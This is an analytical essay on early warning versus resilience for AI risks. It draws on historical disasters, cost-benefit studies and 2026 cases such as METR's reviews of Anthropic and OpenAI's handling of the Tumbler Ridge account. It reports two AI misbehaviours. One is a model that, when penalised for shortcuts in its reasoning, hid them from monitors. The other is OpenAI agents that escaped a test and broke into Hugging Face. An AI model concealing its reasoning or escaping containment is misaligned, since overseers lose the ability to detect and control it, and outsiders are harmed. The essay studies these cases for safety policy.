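The comparison so far assumes that someone detects a capability as soon as it appears in a model, but tests can miss it if they leave out the tools an attacker would use. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation significantly understates the danger, because a model can do more when it has software tools and can act on its own. Booz Allen is a consultancy that works on cyber defence, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point is sound. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because people can keep improving the tools around them for years after the tests.

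It can also be hard to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two, the threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

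With uncertainty that wide, whether an alarm set at exactly two goes off correctly is nearly a matter of chance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date, which is longer than the three months by which open-weight models trail in general ability. For a capability that spread that fast, outside confirmation would have come after the buffer had ended.

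METR had also found weaknesses in Anthropic's previous report, from February. In May, it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked ways AI could greatly accelerate research sooner than the company assumed. Outside review improved the evidence both times, but months after Anthropic had relied on it.

Some warnings come from reading the reasoning a model writes while it works on a task. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall therefore did not show that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have seen a large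 improvement while missing a larger share of the bad behaviour. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A developer's training can therefore lower a monitor's hit rate, and the drop in alarms will look like success. The developer can guard against this by also measuring the behaviour with a method that plays no part in training, such as checking what the model did to the files it was working on. This takes more work than reading the notes, and the developer must repeat it for each new model.

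The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how long a company can take to detect its own AI agents doing harm. OpenAI took several days to recognise the agents as its own, even though they had escaped from a test it had set up. Anthropic may have overlooked the earliest of its three cases for about three months. Both companies already had the records they needed, and looking through them sooner would have cost far less than building a new monitoring system.

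Glasswing provides some evidence on false alarms, at least for software flaws. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real. VulnCheck doubts this figure, because Anthropic has also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. A duplicate isn't a false alarm if the flaw is real, but a maintainer still has to read it. Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of its 34 published reports. For a small team, so many rejected reports are worse than no help, because checking each one takes time away from flaws the team already knows about.

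Even a real flaw seldom leads to an attack. VulnCheck counts 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic, and knows of attackers using two of them. The low number could mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that the other 440 were never of much use to criminals. A hospital choosing which updates to install needs to know which flaws attackers are likely to use, and a list of everything an AI model can find doesn't show that.

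### Who receives the signal

Raschka measured only publicly available models, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This private period could be the most valuable part of the lead time. With a six-month gap after release, a developer that discovers a hacking capability two months before release can give hospitals eight months' warning by telling them at once. Waiting until release would leave them six months, and everyone else would believe the capability was new.

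Outsiders can also misjudge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including Anthropic's latest internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A government relying on public tests would therefore have been late to notice the acceleration. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

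METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic. Anthropic showed it data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, along with forecasts for a future model, and about 15 employees gave interviews. METR still couldn't freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models. It published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

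METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are missing. But they can't judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, which matters because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

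Redaction can delay a government's response even when the conclusion is right. Suppose METR tells a finance ministry that progress has doubled. The ministry must decide whether to bring forward a hospital programme costing billions, but its own experts can't examine the best evidence for doing so. A sceptical minister can point to the published range of 1.1 to 2.9 and wait. Anthropic's worry that publishing the data would help competitors is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out showing the data to government staff who are bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the evidence.

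Employees are another source of warnings, and often the earliest. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

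The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them while trying to do something useful. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, early warning suffers whether or not OpenAI had good grounds to fire them. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may wait for a lawyer's approval before calling an outside evaluator. A three-week delay would use up about a third of the 64 days between Claude Fable 5.1 and a downloadable equivalent.

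## Warnings that came too late or were not acted on

People can receive a warning in time and still fail to act on it. In the worked example, this could remove most of a monitoring system's value. The table gives dates for four well-known disasters and for a 2026 attack by a user of an AI chatbot. COVID-19 has two rows because China and Britain lost time at different stages.

| Case | First usable signal | Effective action | Time between |
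|---|---|---|---|
| Nevado del Ruiz eruption, Colombia | hazard map, 7 October 1985 | none in Armero before the mudflow of 13 November | 37 days |
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 26 December 2004 | bulletin from Hawaii, about an hour after the earthquake | none on most coasts | under 1 hour (Sri Lanka) to 6 hours (Somalia) |
| Boeing 737 MAX | regulator's estimate, 3 December 2018 | US grounding, 13 March 2019 | 100 days |
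| COVID-19, Wuhan | new virus identified, 7 January 2020 | city closed, 23 January | 16 days |
| COVID-19, Britain | international emergency declared, 30 January 2020 | lockdown, 23 March | 53 days |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada | ChatGPT account flagged, June 2025 | none before the attack of 10 February 2026 | about 8 months |

### Where the time went

The Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz had shown signs of unrest for almost a year when geologists presented a hazard map that showed the town of Armero in the path of mudflows. Over the next five weeks, officials could have marked routes to the nearby hills and agreed who would order people to leave. But some politicians and newspapers called the map alarmist, and evacuating the town would have wasted money if nothing happened. The main eruption began just after nine in the evening on 13 November 1985, and the mudflow took more than two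 hours to reach Armero. About 23,000 people died, most of them in the town. The volcanologist Barry Voight, who reconstructed the events, concluded in 1990 that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected the 2004 earthquake off Sumatra within minutes, but at first greatly underestimated its size. About an hour later, it raised its estimate and mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre. By then waves had already destroyed much of the coast of Aceh, in northern Sumatra, and they reached Sri Lanka within the next hour. The centre had no arrangement for alerting governments around the Indian Ocean, and most of those governments had no way to warn people on beaches. Somalia had about six hours between the bulletin and the waves, yet nearly 300 people died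 there. In neighbouring Kenya, officials heard the news from Asia and cleared beaches, and one person died.

A faster bulletin from Hawaii would have done little for Aceh, where the first waves arrived only about 20 minutes after the earthquake. But on the island of Simeulue, which was even closer to the earthquake, only seven of some 78,000 people died. Islanders had passed down the story of a tsunami in 1907, so when the ground shook they ran to the hills without needing an official warning.

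A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Software that Boeing had added to the aircraft pushed its nose down because of one faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond. On 3 December its analysts estimated that without a change to the software, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after most other countries had done so.

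The FAA's estimate of fifteen accidents was a weaker warning than it sounds, because it covered some 4,800 aircraft flying for decades, and only about 350 were in service that winter. At the estimated rate, the chance of another crash between 3 December and 10 March was roughly 1%. Officials who trusted the estimate had some reason to think they could wait for the new software, especially as a grounding would cost Boeing and the airlines a great deal. The second crash suggests that the true risk was much higher, so the FAA erred partly in its estimate and partly in its response.

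The delay in Wuhan came after Chinese scientists had identified the new coronavirus. Police had reprimanded doctors who warned their colleagues, and until 20 January officials told the public there was no clear evidence that the virus spread from person to person. About five million people left the city before the lockdown. Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton estimated that if China had acted two weeks earlier, it would have had 86% fewer cases by the end of February. According to the model by Liu and colleagues, better hospital monitoring might have detected the outbreak about three days sooner.

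Britain had longer to prepare, and could have used February to buy protective equipment and expand testing. On 12 March it stopped testing most people outside hospitals, partly because it didn't have enough tests. Taiwan had begun checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, the day the city announced a cluster of pneumonia cases, and it recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in all of 2020. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, Taiwan had set up a command structure for epidemics and trained people to run it, so it could respond to a warning that was too vague to make most other governments act.

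### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later the account's user, by then 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded.

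OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had examined the account and found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

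If OpenAI had told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police in June, officers could have combined the chats with what the police already knew. Mother Jones (2026) reports that police had gone to the home in 2023 after the future attacker started a fire, and had once confiscated guns there and later returned them. Those weren't the guns used in the attack. It is hard to know whether one more report would have prevented the shooting, since earlier signs of danger had not. But the police had the authority to visit the home and look for weapons, while OpenAI could only close an account. The ban may also have made the danger harder to see, because it ended the conversations that had revealed it.

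OpenAI said it set a high threshold to protect privacy and avoid the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. The rarity of attackers supports some caution. If, to use invented figures, one in ten million of ChatGPT's 800 million users is planning an attack, that is 80 people. A system that catches 80% of them and mistakes one harmless user in 100,000 for an attacker would flag 64 of those people and about 8,000 harmless users. But reviewers had read the material from the June account, and some had been worried enough to argue about calling the police, so the danger was presumably much more likely to be real than with a typical automated flag.

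Why OpenAI did not alert police is now in dispute. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued the company in September, alleging that it knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). They also allege that its global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert police (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies the claims. By its account, its reviewers did not believe the danger was imminent, while the plaintiffs' claims imply that someone thought a referral would do the company too much harm.

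OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company contacts the police. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June account under the new rules. It began revising them with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so the work may have started before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before February, rechecking recently banned accounts under the new rules might have identified this one before the shooting.

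OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, about two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company has not given figures for earlier quarters or said how many referrals led to arrests.

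The law has changed less. Canada's proposed online safety legislation would regulate chatbot companies but would not require them to report violent content to police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). British Columbia has since asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A reporting duty would be hard to draft. Law professor Emily Laidlaw calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

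### Which failures better monitoring would have cured

These delays had five kinds of cause, and most of the cases involve more than one.

| Failure | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Detected too late | the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account | better monitoring |
| No channel | Indian Ocean coasts in 2004 | agreed contacts, sirens, local officials who can clear a beach |
| Not believed | doctors' warnings in Wuhan | firmer evidence, protection for those who give the warning |
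| Too costly to act on | Armero, the 737 MAX | cheaper first steps, compensation, a rule agreed in advance |
| No defence ready | British testing in March 2020 | supplies, laboratories and training paid for beforehand |

Late detection is the only one of the five problems that better monitoring alone can fix. The 2025 shooting at Florida State University is another example of it. Mother Jones reports that the alleged gunman had discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT and asked when the student union would be busiest. OpenAI identified the account only after learning of the attack. Business accounts may be even harder to monitor, because AI companies often promise corporate customers to examine their chats only in exceptional circumstances.

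Monitoring can also help when people doubt a warning because the evidence is thin. Proof in early January that the coronavirus was passing between people would have been hard to dismiss, and a more accurate estimate of the risk might have persuaded the FAA to ground the MAX in December. Better monitoring would have done less for the doctors in Wuhan, because the authorities punished them for speaking.

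More evidence of a threat is little use if the warning can't reach the people at risk. After the 2004 tsunami, countries around the Indian Ocean built a shared warning system, but the final step of getting alerts to residents is still easily disrupted. When a tsunami struck the Indonesian city of Palu in 2018, the earthquake had already cut power and damaged phone masts, so many residents never received the alert. People also need somewhere safe to go, which is why Bangladesh built cyclone shelters.

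Extra monitoring can make things worse if there are too few people to judge the results. A tiny group at OpenAI could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. A more sensitive detector would give that group even more to read. Paying for reviewers, and for specialists who can check a worrying case against other information, would probably help more.

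When acting on a warning is expensive, commitments made in advance can help. A town is more likely to evacuate if the government has promised to pay for lost wages and guard empty houses. An airline regulator is more likely to ground an aircraft if its own rules set the level of risk at which it must do so. These commitments cost little in years without a warning, but officials have to make them before they know who will lose money.

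### Warnings that people heeded

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines is a useful comparison with Armero. After the first explosions on 2 April 1991, Philippine geologists and a US team from a programme founded after the Colombian disaster installed seismometers, drew a hazard map, defined five alert levels and showed officials a film of what volcanoes had done elsewhere. The authorities moved more than 60,000 people before the huge eruption of 15 June, and the two countries' geological agencies estimate that this saved at least 5,000 lives. The new instruments were essential because they supplied the evidence for raising the alert. The alert levels also helped, because officials could widen the evacuation in steps rather than all at once.

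Supporters of early detection often cite Israel's response to poliovirus in 2013. *Metagenomic sequencing to screen for pathogens entering New Zealand* (O'Connell, 2025) uses it to argue for testing wastewater at airports. Laboratories found the virus in sewage from the southern town of Rahat, health workers gave children oral vaccine, and the outbreak ended without any cases of paralysis. Without the sewage tests, Israel might have learned of the virus only when a child became paralysed.

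The laboratory identified the virus in late May, but the oral vaccination campaign did not begin until early August, some ten weeks later. Israel could tolerate the delay because most of its children had already received an injected vaccine, which prevents paralysis but does little to stop the virus from spreading through the gut. The sewage tests led officials to add the oral vaccine, which does limit the spread, and the earlier injections protected children while officials prepared the campaign. A country with few vaccinated children could have received the same warning just as early and still had cases of paralysis.

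In 1976 the United States acted on a warning that proved wrong. In February a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new swine flu, and tests suggested that about 230 others had caught it. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole population. Vaccinations began in October, although the virus had not spread beyond the base. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when the government suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

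The government later asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to review the episode. They found that the experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%, but nobody had asked for them. Preparing for a danger of that size was reasonable, but the government mistakenly treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. It could have made the vaccine in the spring, stored it, and waited for a second outbreak before giving it to anyone. A pandemic might then have spread briefly before vaccination began, but a false alarm would have cost only money.

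Hospitals could divide their response to an AI warning in the same way. They could test backups and prepare to cut remote access when an evaluation finds a new hacking skill, then cut it when another hospital reports an attack. OpenAI also had more options in June 2025 than calling the police or closing the account. Mother Jones describes threat assessment teams of mental health and law enforcement specialists who gather more information about a person before deciding how to intervene. Such a team could have taken the case at a lower threshold than the police, if it had a lawful way to receive the chats.

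### From these cases to AI

People remember disasters much better than averted ones. Suppose officials receive 100 accurate warnings, act successfully on 80 and ignore 20. A historian who studies only the resulting disasters will find 20 ignored warnings and no heeded ones. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that people will dismiss AI warning shots, and it may be right, but famous failures can't establish how likely that is.

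Even when a warning prevents violence, it may be impossible to show that it did. OpenAI links to a report about a Brazilian farmer as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The farmer is accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that investigators received the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Nobody can prove that the arrest prevented a murder, even if it did. The case also can't be one of the 200 referrals from the third quarter, because the farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested in June.

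The choice of cases also creates a bias in the other direction. The first table includes only disasters with a signal that somebody could have used and leaves out dangers that nobody noticed, so it makes detection look less important than it is. HIV, for instance, spread for decades before doctors identified AIDS. Monitoring had already worked in the cases of Armero and the 737 MAX, so a funder can't infer from them that monitoring is rarely the problem.

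Hindsight also makes signals look clearer than they were. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe moved more than 70,000 people away from the volcano La Soufrière for months, and no major eruption followed. A Colombian official who hesitated nine years later may have been acting reasonably. OpenAI's reviewers are even harder to judge, because none of the June 2025 chats were public when Mother Jones reported on them. In October The Canadian Press reported that OpenAI was contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the attack. A coroner's inquest may reveal more.

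Of the historical cases, the 737 MAX is probably the closest parallel to a dangerous AI model. Boeing was selling a profitable product and held much of the evidence about its faults. While a fix was being developed, the FAA relied on advice to pilots. Governments could face the same choice between withdrawing a popular AI model and waiting for a fix, with stronger pressure to wait if hospitals and banks depend on it. The FAA could ground every American 737 MAX on the day it decided to, but no regulator could shut down every copy of an open-weight model, so after a delay of 100 days it might be too late for anyone to act.

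Acting on warnings about AI users can also make later warnings rarer. As OpenAI refers more users to the police, those with the most to hide may stop telling ChatGPT their plans. The company could then report fewer alarming chats even if the number of planned attacks had not fallen.

To learn how often people heed AI warnings, researchers would need a record of every warning, including those that came to nothing. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. Law professor Geist (2026) argues that AI companies should have to disclose their rules for escalating a case and yearly totals of what they pass to governments and police. If police also recorded what they found after each referral, and checked attackers' accounts for warnings that nobody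 had passed on, a government could begin to estimate how many alarms were real and how many real threats the companies had missed.

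## What resilience has been shown to buy

Governments have paid for both storm warnings and stronger buildings for decades, so natural disasters offer the most direct comparison of the two kinds of spending. Economists usually compare them by benefit-cost ratio, which is the average value of the harm a measure prevents divided by its cost. A flood wall that costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of damage over its life has a ratio of 4:1.

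### The ratio for early warning

The Global Commission on Adaptation's *Adapt Now* (2019) gives early warning systems a benefit-cost ratio of at least 10:1 and climate-resilient infrastructure a ratio of about 4:1. On a quick reading, these figures favor funding warnings first.

The support for 10:1 is thin. PreventionWeb's *Are we stating the facts?* tries to trace the figure to its origin. The closest match is a 2007 speech by the head of the World Meteorological Organization about the value of weather services to the whole economy. For disasters alone, the speech suggested about 7:1.

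The commission also says that 24 hours' warning of a storm or heatwave can cut damage by 30%. That number seems to come from a graph in a 1970 study of floods on one American river, the Susquehanna, and PreventionWeb advises people to stop using it. The United Nations' *Fast Facts* (2025) still repeated it in December 2025.

A third claim is that spending $800 million in developing countries would prevent losses of $3–16 billion a year. It probably comes from a World Bank paper, *A Cost Effective Solution to Reduce Disaster Losses in Developing Countries* (Hallegatte, 2012), which estimated what those countries would gain from weather services and warnings as good as Europe's. In the paper, the $800 million is a yearly cost, and training brings the yearly total to about $1 billion.

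| Yearly benefit | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less damage to property | $0.3 billion | $2 billion |
| Lives saved | $0.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Everyday gains in farming, energy, transport and other business | $3 billion | $30 billion |

Adding all three rows gives a ratio between 4 and 36. Most of that comes from the last row, which counts benefits other than disaster warning, such as a farmer choosing a better week to plant. For disasters alone, the ratio is between 1 and 5.5.

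Even that range looks slightly high. Hallegatte assumes that better warnings would cut weather deaths in developing countries from 7.5 to 4 per million people a year. Among 5.7 billion people, that would save about 20,000 lives. The paper instead gives 23,000, which is roughly the number who would still die. With 20,000, the ratio for disasters runs from about 0.9 to 4.9, so at the low end the warnings would cost slightly more than the benefits are worth.

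The figure in the property row depends on how much damage a warning prevents, and Hallegatte cites estimates for floods ranging from 6% to more than 50%. Before the 2002 floods in Saxony, the authorities gave 20 hours' notice, but 45% of businesses didn't receive the warning directly from them. In areas flooded that year, 65% of the residents who did nothing to protect their belongings said they had heard too late.

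Hallegatte also assumes that false alarms cost nothing when estimating the value of flood warnings, but acknowledges that they do have a cost. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates one part of that cost, the time people spend under warnings. Between 1996 and 2004, it finds, Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings, time worth $2.7 billion a year. Many were a safe distance from the storm, because the weather service warned whole counties.

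### The ratio for stronger buildings

The most thorough figures for standing defences come from the United States. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) estimates the future losses from floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and fires that better construction would prevent.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting recent building codes instead of those of about 1990 | $1.2 billion a year | $13 billion a year | 11:1 |
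| Building to a higher standard than the code | $4 billion a year | $16 billion a year | 4:1 |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | $520 billion | $2,200 billion | 4:1 |
| Strengthening utilities and transport | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 4:1 |
| Federal grants for protective work | $27 billion | $160 billion | 6:1 |

The return on building codes is therefore about the same as the popular figure for warnings, and higher than Hallegatte's figure for disasters alone. But the institute didn't estimate the value of warning systems, and it lists whether governments should cut spending on them as an open question.

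The two sets of ratios also treat time differently. Economists count a future dollar as worth less than a present one, and the institute asks whether the 7% annual discount rate in federal budget rules makes sense. At 7%, a dollar saved in 50 years is worth about 3 cents today, and at 2% it is worth 37 cents. The rate can therefore determine whether a stronger house looks like a good investment. Hallegatte compares each year's costs with the same year's benefits, so the rate makes no difference.

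How long a defence lasts matters even more for AI. A house may stand for 75 years, but a hospital will replace its software much sooner, and attackers will look for ways around it. A defence against AI-assisted attacks therefore has fewer years to repay its cost, so the 11:1 ratio from building codes can't simply be applied to it.

### Why the higher ratio may not get the next dollar

A budget should go wherever the next dollar prevents the most harm, and an average benefit-cost ratio may not show where that is. For new houses on the most exposed coasts in Texas, the building institute finds a ratio of about 20:1 when the first floor is two feet above the level of a once-in-a-century flood. At eight feet the ratio is still 9:1, but the institute stops there because raising the house further would cost more than it saved.

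Some investments with high returns need little money. The Global Commission on Adaptation expects early warning to bring net benefits of $0.1 trillion by 2030 and resilient infrastructure $4.0 trillion. If its benefit-cost ratios are right, this implies spending about $11 billion on warnings and $1.3 trillion on infrastructure. A government could fund warnings first because their ratio is much higher and still put more than 99% of the money into infrastructure. The commission cautions that its figures aren't fully comparable across sectors.

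A single ratio for "resilience" also combines measures with very different returns. In American homes in earthquake-prone areas, strapping the water heater to the frame of the house returns 24:1 because it prevents fires, while strapping down televisions returns 2:1. Ratios for warning systems vary even more, from 0.93 to more than 500 in a review of nine projects in Asia cited by Hallegatte.

Comparisons within one city avoid some of these problems. In a World Bank study of Tunis, a warning system had a benefit-cost ratio above 5, while physical barriers and building improvements had ratios between 1 and 2. This is better evidence for warnings than the global figures, but the result depends on what Tunis already had and which dangers it faced.

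Hallegatte uses Mumbai to explain why a city may still need both better drains and early warning. Better drains could prevent the floods that come almost every year, when repeatedly evacuating whole districts would be impractical. Drains can't cope with rain as heavy as that of July 2005, but evacuation can save lives then. Similarly, a hospital needs secure software to stop ordinary break-in attempts, because staff can't shut off remote access every week. An alarm is more useful for the rare attack that gets past the software.

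### Bangladesh's cyclones

Advocates of early warning often cite Bangladesh, where three severe cyclones killed far fewer people each time.

| Cyclone | Deaths | People who knew of the danger | People who moved to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 (Bhola) | 300,000 or more | about 90% | about 1% reached sturdy buildings |
| 1991 (Gorky) | about 140,000 | 60% | no comparable figure |
| 2007 (Sidr) | about 3,400 | over 85% | 40% evacuated |

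The surveys asked different questions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Neil Frank and S. A. Husain, who reported the figures in the 1970 row in 1971, found that most people had heard a storm was coming, but few had anywhere strong enough to shelter and many didn't know how bad it would be.

After the 1970 disaster, the government and the Red Crescent set up a preparedness programme with volunteers, a warning system and public shelters. In 2007 volunteers spread the warning by megaphone, bicycle-mounted loudspeaker and house-to-house visits, and about 3.2 million people left their homes. Hallegatte credits good forecasts, early warning and the shelters for most of the fall in deaths since 1991.

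Greater awareness alone can't explain the 98% fall in deaths. The share of people who hadn't heard the warning dropped from 40% to about 15%. Even if everyone who died in 1991 had missed the warning, that change would have cut deaths by only a little over 60%, to about 50,000.

Shelter made a large difference. Caryn Bern and colleagues surveyed survivors of the 1991 cyclone and found that everyone who reached a brick or concrete building survived, while about 22% of those who didn't reach one died. The survey was small and not random, and people who lived near a strong building may have been safer in other ways. But the gap is very wide. Bangladesh built many more shelters after 1991, although only about 60% of them were usable when Sidr struck.

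The storms differed too. To explain why Sidr killed so few people, the geographer Bimal Kanti Paul pointed to its shorter duration, its time and place of landfall, and the coastal embankments. Sidr came ashore near the Sundarbans, a large mangrove forest that shields the villages behind it. Part of the fall in deaths was therefore luck, and simply comparing the two storms can't show how much of the rest was due to forecasts, shelters or embankments.

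Adding up separate estimates wouldn't solve this, because the sum can count the same lives twice. Suppose a warning and a shelter together save 1,000 people in a village, and either one alone saves nobody. An analyst who values the warning with the shelter already in place will credit it with 1,000 lives, and one who values the shelter with the warning already in place will credit it with the same 1,000. Both estimates are correct, but adding them gives 2,000 lives saved when the true total is 1,000.

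Unlike warnings, embankments protect people without requiring them to act. Inside Climate News' *Benefits of Investing in Climate Adaptation Far Outweigh Costs, Commission Says* reports that the Global Commission on Adaptation presented Bangladesh as an example of combining warnings, shelters, stronger buildings and public awareness. That is a fairer account than crediting the warnings alone.

### Preparedness scores and trust

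Benefit-cost ratios for disaster spending measure the return on particular investments. Pandemic planners have tried to score the preparedness of whole countries, which is closer to what a government would want for AI, and COVID-19 put those scores to the test.

The Global Health Security Index rates countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first and Britain second out of 195 countries. In 2020 both had far more COVID-19 deaths per million people than many countries that had scored lower.

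In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries. After adjusting for factors such as age and population density, they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising every country to Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, and raising trust between people to Denmark's level would have prevented about 40%.

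The condition matters because countries with high trust differ from others in many ways, and the researchers had to estimate infections where few people took tests. The finding on preparedness scores is also disputed. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, compared the scores with excess deaths, adjusted for age and under-reporting. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths by this measure, though the United States remained an exception. Preparedness scores may therefore help predict deaths, but a place at the top of the ranking was a poor guide to how well a country would cope.

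One likely reason is that the index mostly measured what countries had, such as laboratories and plans. It couldn't measure whether leaders would use them or whether the public would cooperate. The same problem would arise if officials asked hospitals to disconnect their networks because of an AI-assisted attack, since a written plan would help only if the hospitals believed the officials.

Trust is hard to budget for because no ministry knows what another percentage point would cost, and earning it could take years. Needless alarms can reduce it. Hallegatte notes that New Orleans had evacuated unnecessarily for hurricanes in 1998 and 2004, which made it harder to persuade residents to leave before Katrina in 2005. Spending on more accurate warnings can therefore protect the trust that a later response depends on.

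### Measuring resilience to AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that resilience efforts for AI are uneven and largely untested. It says they may stay small because their benefits spread across society, which leaves each organisation that could pay for them with too little reason to do so.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how ready a country is. Assessors first decide what they want to measure and then choose indicators that can stand in for it. The framework groups the indicators under three headings:

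- vulnerability, meaning the conditions that expose a society to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services
- coping capacity, or the means to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as trained security staff and medical stockpiles
- adaptive capacity, the longer-term policies that make harm less likely or less severe, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some indicators are close to what matters, such as how quickly organisations install software fixes, which directly affects how many of them an attacker can break into. Others are rough substitutes, such as the number of people on the programming site GitHub as an estimate of how many security professionals a country has. Several measure detection, including incident tracking and disease monitoring, so a country's total would mix early warning with resilience.

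Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They identified gaps in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and government cybersecurity. But they gave no overall score, and without a standard for adequate resilience they couldn't say whether Australia was well enough prepared. Many of their sources were rankings, and a country can rank above its neighbours even when all of them are unprepared.

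Gandhi and colleagues found the Global Health Security Index their most useful source for biological risks because it publishes its detailed scores. But COVID-19 exposed a weakness in the index, since good facilities didn't ensure a good response, and an AI resilience score that borrows from it may have the same weakness. Gandhi and colleagues call their framework a preliminary input to planning, and it works best that way, as a list of gaps to investigate.

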